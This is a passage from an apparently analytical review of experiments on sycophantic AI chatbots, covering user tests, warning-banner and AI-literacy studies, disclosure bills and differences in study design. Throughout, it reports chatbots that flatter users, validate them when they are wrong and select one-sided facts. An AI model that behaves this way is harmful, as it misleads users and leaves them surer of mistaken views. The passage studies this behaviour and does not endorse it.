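These participants had an advantage over the students because the conflicts were not their own and they knew from the questions which fault to look for. Without such prompting, people can mistake agreement for fairness, as did the participants in Rathje and colleagues' political experiments who considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased.

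### How users test their chatbots

In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues analysed, some users describe their own tests for sycophancy. The simplest is to watch for stock phrases, such as an opening "Perfect" or "Fantastic" whatever the question. Other users ask about something they already know, like the quality of their own writing, or pretend to be someone else. Some put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or look the answer up in a book. Others reword a question to see whether ChatGPT reverses its answer.

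Each of these tests can mislead users. A chatbot may contradict itself because its answers vary at random rather than because it is sycophantic. A second chatbot may share the first one's bias, since all 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Comparing versions from memory is unreliable. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and later ones as sycophantic, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update for sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues selected posts by keyword, so their data cannot show what share of users notice sycophancy.

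Some users who do notice try to prevent sycophancy through custom instructions or by phrasing their questions differently. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions, which tell the chatbot how to behave in every conversation. One Reddit user had set theirs to challenge faulty reasoning and was pleased with the result, but a student in *Invisible Saboteurs* had asked for honesty instead of validation and found that it didn't work. Another Reddit user advised against revealing the answer you expect. They argued that saying you felt ill after eating a banana and asking whether bananas cause allergies encourages the chatbot to say yes, while asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas gets a more balanced reply.

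Some people skip over the assistant's compliments. That saves time, but it would not protect them from the assistant's choice of facts, which changed political opinions more than validation did. Neither study measured whether any of these strategies led people to more accurate beliefs.

### Three banners above a chat

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a warning reduces the influence of sycophantic AI, which noticing the sycophancy often doesn't do. They recruited 2,800 people through Prolific and analysed data from 2,610. As in the live study by Cheng and colleagues, participants discussed a real dispute of their own with GPT-4o. Everyone got the sycophantic assistant from that study, with the same instructions.

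The four groups differed only in which banner, if any, stayed above the chat throughout. One group saw no banner. The second saw a disclosure, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third saw a warning that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that this had been shown to have "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

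The table gives effect sizes (d) compared with no banner, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two outcomes. A fall in perceived rightness or a rise in repair intention would mean the banner had reduced the assistant's influence.

| Outcome | Basic disclosure | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
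| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Perceived rightness | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Repair intention | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

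The basic disclosure had no detectable effect on any outcome, perhaps because participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Both stronger banners made people trust the assistant less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. The one that mentioned harms also lowered ratings of the replies' quality (d = −0.14). Neither banner significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends.

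Even the effects on ratings were small. A person who saw a banner throughout the conversation warning of unearned agreement would rate the chatbot as less objective than a person who saw no banner about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect.

### How far the experiment supports its title

Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that a confidence interval excluding any benefit as large as d = 0.15 would count as evidence that a banner did not meaningfully reduce the assistant's influence. For perceived rightness, the two stronger banners do not meet this criterion, since their intervals extend to 0.19 and 0.20, and the basic disclosure is borderline at 0.15. For repair intention, the basic disclosure and the warning about harms meet it, but the plain sycophancy warning does not, since its interval extends to 0.17.

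The abstract's claim that the warnings did "not reliably reduce" the assistant's influence fits these results. The title's "but not its influence" is too strong, because a small benefit remains possible. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.09 on perceived rightness would take about 1,900 people in each group, roughly three times as many as the experiment had.

The contrast between perception and influence is also smaller than it seems. With the strongest banner, perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 and perceived rightness by 0.09. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The contrast is clearer for repair intention, which that banner left practically unchanged.

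Even an effective warning might have had a small average effect, because some participants had presumably behaved well in their disputes and had no reason to revise their opinion of themselves. The banner warned that the chatbot might agree with people who were wrong, but it gave participants no way to tell whether they were wrong in their own dispute. If half the participants needed correcting and the warning moved only them, by 0.2, the average would have moved by 0.1.

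All four groups used a sycophantic assistant, so nobody can calculate what share of sycophancy's effect the banners removed. The paper describes the stronger banners as "offsetting" inflated trust, but showing this would also require a group with a non-sycophantic assistant. In the live study by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic assistant raised perceived rightness by roughly d = 0.6 compared with one that condemned the user. A benefit of 0.2 would be a third of that gap. The gap would probably be smaller compared with a neutral assistant, so the same benefit could be a much larger share of it.

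### Warnings that worked better

A warning reduced an AI's influence when the AI argued against people's views. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. The chatbot was instructed to change their minds. It argued against each participant's initial view, except that for people near the middle of the scale, the direction was chosen at random.

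Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue". Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference beyond the general warning.

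Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced AI's influence without significantly lowering people's trust in generative AI in general. The sycophancy banners did not reliably reduce influence, but they lowered people's trust in the chatbot they had just used. Because the two papers measured different kinds of trust, their results may be less opposed than they seem.

The effects on influence may also be more similar than they look. Halving the change in attitudes meant reducing it by about two points on a 100-point scale. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be d = 0.08, the same as the estimated effect of the sycophancy warning on perceived rightness. Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small reduction partly because they measured attitudes both before and after the chat. Ibrahim and colleagues measured perceived rightness only afterwards, so differences between people's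 disputes made their estimate noisier.

There may also be a real difference between resisting an opponent and resisting a sycophantic assistant. A person who resists an opponent keeps their original view, and the warning gives them a reason to. To resist a sycophantic assistant, the wedding guest has to move away from a comfortable view and consider that skipping the wedding was unfair. Knowing the assistant is biased gives them a reason to ignore its support, but no argument for the friend's side.

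Orchinik and Rand's warnings worked, but this does not seem to be because the subject was politics. In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, Marvel and Ju (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy in political discussions. Inoculation means warning people about a form of influence before they meet it. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused.

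Puppart and Aru (2025) also found that a short AI literacy intervention did not reduce people's over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. Their study looked at wrong answers in general, not at agreement with the user.

### Why a warning might fail

One explanation from Ibrahim and colleagues is that a warning changes people's considered opinion of the assistant, while sycophancy works through the feeling of being understood. None of the banners significantly reduced that feeling, which their three-way choice experiment had linked to a preference for the sycophantic assistant.

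But participants rated feeling understood partly by how validated and affirmed the chatbot had made them feel. People warned that a chatbot validates its users have no reason to deny that it validated them. The explanation also fits poorly with the live study by Cheng and colleagues, in which the assistant's verdict mattered even though both assistants had instructions to be empathic. Feeling understood may better explain why people like an assistant than why they adopt its verdict.

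Another possibility is that people accept the warning but think it applies to others, which psychologists call the third-person effect. This would explain why the stronger banners lowered people's opinion of the chatbot more clearly than their opinion of their own behaviour. The students who knew that everyday chatbots flatter but missed it in the one they were using also fit this idea, although they may just have been busy. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether participants thought they were at risk themselves. Researchers could test the idea by asking participants this, or by attaching the warning to a particular reply ("You have described only your side of this") instead of placing a general one above the chat.

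Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a label may give people a false sense that they understand how the system works, which could make them rely on it more. But in their experiment, the stronger banners made people less willing to return to the assistant, and no banner significantly increased its influence.

Another explanation comes from the mathematical models. The informed user simulated by Chandra and colleagues knew the assistant's strategy but could still be misled by true facts the assistant had selected. People who see a banner likewise learn that an assistant is biased, but not what it left out. If the assistant reminds the wedding guest how exhausted they were before the trip, that fact is true and relevant with or without a banner.

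Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that people can discount selected facts to some extent, since half the chatbots in their housing experiment were told to argue from facts. But their warning mentioned selective information, whereas the sycophancy banners mentioned only agreement and validation. Putting their wording above a sycophantic chatbot would show whether the wording or the direction of the argument mattered.

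People might also become less wary over time, as they seemed to with Chan and Sengupta's flattering shop leaflet. Ibrahim and colleagues questioned participants straight after the chat, so the reduced wish to return may not last.

### Disclosure laws

Ibrahim and colleagues connect their experiment to two state bills, California's SB 243 on companion chatbots and New York's S9051, which prohibits AI companies from using features considered unsafe for minors. They say recent legislative proposals on social uses of AI focus on telling users plainly that they are talking to an AI. The basic disclosure in the experiment, which corresponds to this kind of statement, had no detectable effect.

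That result is a good reason to doubt that such a notice would reduce sycophancy's influence. It also agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a reply swayed people about as much whether they thought an AI or a person wrote it.

A notice may still help in other ways, such as keeping people from mistaking a companion chatbot for a person, but the banner experiment cannot show whether it does. Its participants were mostly aged 25 to 44 and had one short conversation, while the proposals focus especially on minors, some of whom may talk to the same character for months.

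Prohibiting a feature changes the product, so unlike a warning label, it does not depend on users' reactions. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise recommend changing how models behave, for example by having them present several perspectives or ask questions that help users think through a dispute before offering any validation. They did not test either change in this experiment.

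## Why the studies disagree and what their designs can show

In some experiments, people who used a sycophantic assistant became surer of themselves or did worse at a task. In others, they did no worse than people who used a different assistant, or slightly better than people who used none. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers made different comparisons. Each result in the table describes the people who used the sycophantic assistant, relative to the comparison group.

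| Experiment | Comparison | Instruction to the sycophantic assistant | Task | Length | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live study | Challenging | Treat the user's actions as justified | A past conflict | 8 rounds | GPT-4o | Surer they were right, less willing to make amends |
| Rathje and colleagues | Challenging, default, chat about pets | Validate the user's view | Politics | One short chat | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | More extreme, more certain |
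| Ibrahim and colleagues, long trial | Neutral | Affirm the user | Questionable personal choices | 12 chats in 3 weeks | GPT-4o | Slightly less satisfied with social life, no less humble |
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | None (default model) | Number puzzle | 3 rounds | GPT-5.1 | Fewer right answers, probably more confident |
| *Invisible Saboteurs* | Corrective | Validate the user, mistakes included | Repairing programs | 10–15 minutes | GPT-4.1 | Much worse programs |
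| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Default | Agree gently, or agree always | Public issues, emails | Up to 7 turns per issue | GPT-5.4-mini | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, default chat | No AI | None (default model, typical of the market) | 30 decisions | About 3 minutes each | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | Choices less polarised, smaller errors |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic chat | No AI | Help the user feel confident (beyond any product tested) | 30 decisions | About 3 minutes each | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | Choices about the same, confidence more polarised |

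### A critic or no advice

Suppose people have to estimate the cost of a new bathroom, and the true figure is £8,000 (all the numbers here are invented). People who get no advice guess £6,000 on average. A sycophantic assistant calls each user's guess sensible, so the average stays at £6,000. A challenging assistant tells every user they have forgotten something, and the average rises to £7,500.

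The sycophantic assistant looks harmful compared with the challenging one, because its users are wrong by £2,000 instead of £500, but it looks harmless compared with no advice, since people would have been wrong by £2,000 anyway. The gap between the two assistants is the effect of affirmation (here zero) plus the effect of criticism (here £1,500), and an experiment with only those two groups cannot separate them. If the bathroom had really cost £6,000, the challenging assistant would have talked people out of the right answer, and the sycophantic one would have looked helpful.

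The experiments on quarrels by Cheng and colleagues had no control group without AI, and participants rated their behaviour only after the chat, so the data do not show which group's judgements changed. Rathje and colleagues also asked participants for their views beforehand, which helps but can't replace a no-AI control. People may grow surer just by putting their case into words, as some did in the study of financial misconceptions by Ross and colleagues.

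Comparing a flattering assistant with a critic is still useful. If criticism would have saved people £1,500, a company that sells them the flattering assistant has withheld something valuable, even though its customers are no worse off than before.

A control group that gets no advice can't reveal the harm a sycophantic assistant could do by replacing a better adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann's control group went straight to the decision, but someone without a chatbot might have phoned a builder. The charity experiment by Maier and colleagues comes closer to testing this, because one group discussed the decision with another person.

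### Whether an assistant can be neutral

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments lacked a neutral condition, and report that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. For example, if the wedding guest asks whether they were wrong and the assistant answers that people differ on what friendship demands, the guest may well take that as a "no". When Cheng and colleagues checked their measure, two students trained as annotators sorted 800 replies into four categories and agreed on only 49%, mainly because they disagreed about which replies were neutral and which implicitly approving. They agreed on 84% when they only had to separate explicit approval from disapproval.

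That is a weak reason for leaving out the neutral condition. A neutral group would have shown how much approval people read into neutral replies, and a control group that used no AI would have avoided the problem. The observation also matters to developers, because a model that gives noncommittal replies instead of endorsing users may still reassure them.

Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from their neutral assistant's replies. They checked all their assistants using pre-study tests, a language model's ratings of sample conversations, and participants' ratings of how much the assistant had validated and challenged them. Such checks can show that one assistant validated people less than another, but it is harder to show that people thought the neutral assistant took no side.

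The trial understates the effect of affirmation if some participants still read approval into the neutral replies. It overstates the effect if removing the validating phrases made those replies cold or stilted, because the neutral group then also lost some ordinary warmth. The second problem is probably not severe, since people rated the two assistants' practical advice about equally and came to feel more understood by the neutral one over time.

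For personal advice, Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral assistant is a reasonable comparison. It would work less well for quarrels, where people ask who is right and may take the lack of an answer to mean they did nothing wrong. An assistant free to agree or disagree on the merits would be a more natural comparison there, but researchers would have to decide which of its judgments were fair.

### How strong the sycophancy was

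Cheng and colleagues state that their sycophantic assistant endorsed users about as often as leading products do. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their more sycophantic chatbot showed more sycophancy than any of the 54 other models they tested. If both are right, the level of sycophancy that the researchers instructed their chatbots to show was ordinary in the first experiment and extreme in the second.

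Both findings can be right, because the two teams measured different behaviour. Cheng and colleagues counted how often a model explicitly endorsed what someone had done in a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in a model's first reply about an economic decision.

Each measure also fails to capture some forms of sycophancy. Two assistants that endorse nearly everything get the same endorsement rate, even if one is far more effusive. In their comparison of models, Conlon and Schwardmann scored the 24.4% of cases with no argument on either side as evenly balanced, so a reply that only said "Great plan!" would have counted as balanced. Their separate ratings of agreement and flattery should catch such replies, and every model favoured the user on average on those ratings too.

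The same instruction can also affect some models more than others. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra sentence changed GPT-5.2's effect on choices far more than GPT-4o's, so two teams could use identical instructions and still test different amounts of sycophancy.

The effect of making an assistant more agreeable may also depend on how agreeable it already is. On one set of test questions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the default assistant matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, about halfway between the objective assistant (54.8%) and the strongly sycophantic one (89.5%). Yet only the objective assistant's ratings differed clearly from the default's. If people hardly respond to agreement beyond the default level, experiments that compare a more sycophantic model with a default one will find little effect.

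### Which cases the researchers picked

Ibrahim and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues in their written scenarios, chose situations in which affirmation was mostly unwarranted. Conlon and Schwardmann instead used an existing list of tasks.

Suppose affirmation makes decisions worse by one point when people are wrong and has no effect when they are right. If people are wrong a fifth of the time, an experiment on typical cases will find an average harm of 0.2 points, while an experiment on selected mistakes will find a harm of 1 point. The larger figure measures the effect of unwarranted agreement, and the smaller one also depends on how often agreement is unwarranted. Conlon and Schwardmann's list consists of problems that interest economists, so it is not a sample of everyday life either.

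The effects may also depend on how much people already know about a subject. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The researchers chose this system because it is not widely known. They varied whether the AI's information favoured or opposed the system and whether its tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information had a strong effect on attitudes, and the tone had a smaller one. Both effects were weaker among people who had come across the system before.

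The slant did not depend on what the participant thought, so the experiment tested persuasion with added flattery, not agreement with the user. Its result still fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts changed opinions more than validation did. Familiarity with the topic can't explain all of the disagreement between studies. Rathje and colleagues changed opinions on abortion and gun control, which most Americans have heard argued for years, but Conlon and Schwardmann report that Sun and Wang's participants barely changed their attitudes to driverless cars during the chat.

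### Intentions, memories and one side of the story

Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chat polarised participants' confidence but not their choices. An experiment that measures only confidence could therefore show polarisation where one that records choices would show none.

It is also hard to tell how many fewer apologies a half-point drop in repair intention represents. Participants in the live study discussed a past conflict, and some may have apologised long before, so they would have little reason to agree that they should apologise now. Random assignment should spread these people evenly across the two groups, so they do not bias the comparison.

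Personal disputes have no known right answer, and the assistant gets only one side's account. The wedding guest might not mention that they had promised to give a speech. A careful human adviser who heard the same account might also say that the guest did nothing terrible. Agreement can therefore be reasonable given what the adviser knows and still mislead the guest.

Researchers could partly solve this problem without deciding who was right. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* includes a test that gives a model the same conflict twice, told from opposite sides, and counts how often it clears both parties. A similar method could work with people. Suppose the guest and the friend each accept 30% of the blame. If nobody else was at fault, the shares should add up to 100%, so 40% is missing. If each then talks to a sycophantic assistant and accepts only 20%, the missing share grows to 60%. At least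 one of them must have moved further from the correct split, whatever it is.

### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants who work out the purpose of a study may give the answers they think the researchers want. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people wrote their impressions of the AI's response before rating how right or wrong their own behaviour was. For the written scenarios, they also described how they might feel and act after reading the response. These tasks drew attention to the AI's verdict just before the rating, and may have encouraged some people to answer in line with it.

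The warning-label experiment provides some evidence that participants were not mainly trying to please the researchers. Its stronger banners nearly revealed the study's purpose by telling participants that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. If participants had mainly wanted to please the researchers, they should have become noticeably more self-critical, and they did not. However, they reported less trust in the chatbot, and some of that drop could come from participants repeating what the banner had just told them.

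Conlon and Schwardmann's participants tried both kinds of chatbot, so the default one might have seemed critical by contrast with the flattering one. In that case, its moderating effect should have grown as people gained experience with both. The effect was 0.18 standard deviations in the first five tasks and 0.24 in the last five, but the difference was not significant. Participants also knew that the half of them with the most engaged and on-topic conversations would earn a bonus, so they may have paid more attention to the advice than people normally do.

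### Short chats, American participants and old models

Most of the experiments in the table ended after one sitting, and some gave very little advice. Conlon and Schwardmann instructed their chatbots to reply in about two sentences, and the chatbot wrote about 160 words in a whole conversation. A longer conversation would leave room for more useful information but also more affirmation, so it is hard to predict which way the result would change.

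Most participants were Americans who take surveys for pay. Conlon and Schwardmann's sample resembled the adult population in gender and race, but 58.7% had at least a four-year degree, compared with 33.6% of American adults. Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. both caution that their results may not hold where social norms differ. For instance, disagreement from an assistant might offend people more in some countries, which would widen the gap in approval between sycophantic and challenging assistants.

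Most large trials in other countries, including those by Kirk and colleagues and Luettgau and colleagues in Britain and by Choi and colleagues in South Korea, did not set out to vary sycophancy. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) includes a study that surveyed 1,100 people in nine languages across ten countries, among them Nigeria, Indonesia and Egypt. The effects of humanlike chatbot design on engagement and trust differed around the world, which is some indirect evidence that reactions to sycophancy differ too. Detecting such differences would take larger samples. With 100 people in each country, a comparison between two countries has a margin of error of about 0.28 standard deviations, which is larger than many of the effects of sycophancy.

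Several separate teams, including Cheng and colleagues, Rathje and colleagues, and Hall and Hart, have found that people like a sycophantic assistant more than a challenging one. But the evidence on repair intention comes mainly from one group. The warning-label experiment reused that group's live chat but had no non-sycophantic condition, so it does not count as a replication. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee co-wrote the papers on the original conflict experiments, the warning labels and the three-week trial. Such overlap is normal in a young field and does not make the results wrong, but a replication by a different team with its own materials would be a stronger check.

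The warning-label experiment, the three-week trial and Cheng and colleagues' written scenarios also all used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Results from default conditions go out of date fastest, because they depend on how a particular model behaves when nobody tells it to agree. Results from instructed conditions should last longer, because a person who reads "you were not in the wrong" will probably react in much the same way whichever model wrote it.

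### Which disagreements remain

The results on quarrels and on paid decisions conflict much less when the studies are compared on the same basis. Conlon and Schwardmann's reassuring result comes from comparing AI advice with no advice, which Cheng and colleagues did not do. When Conlon and Schwardmann compare their two chatbots, they also find that more sycophancy pushes people towards their initial position.

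The political experiments also look closer to the paid decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann report that default models had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiments, chatting with a default model did not significantly polarise confidence (a change of −0.05 standard deviations, p = 0.18). Models instructed to be sycophantic made people more confident in their initial position in both sets of experiments.

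It is still unclear why AI instructed to be sycophantic made political opinions more extreme than those of a control group that got no advice on the subject, but did not push choices with money at stake further apart than no chat did. Politics may be more closely tied to identity, opinions may be easier to change than choices involving money, or the chats in the experiment with money at stake may have been too short. Settling this would require an experiment that changes one of these features and keeps the others fixed.

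People using the default model did badly in the number puzzle, while the default chat made people more accurate in the paid tasks with correct answers. These results are hard to reconcile, but Batista and Griffiths compared the default model with random examples in the puzzle, and their participants had no other source of evidence. Adding a group that chose its own numbers would show whether people do worse with the default model than alone.

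Nobody has yet shown whether today's assistants leave people more self-righteous about a quarrel than they would have been without AI. Researchers could find out by repeating the live study with five groups: four using a sycophantic, default, neutral or challenging assistant, and one writing about the conflict without AI. They would need about 392 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between any two groups. The total of 1,960 is fewer than the 2,610 people in the warning-label experiment.
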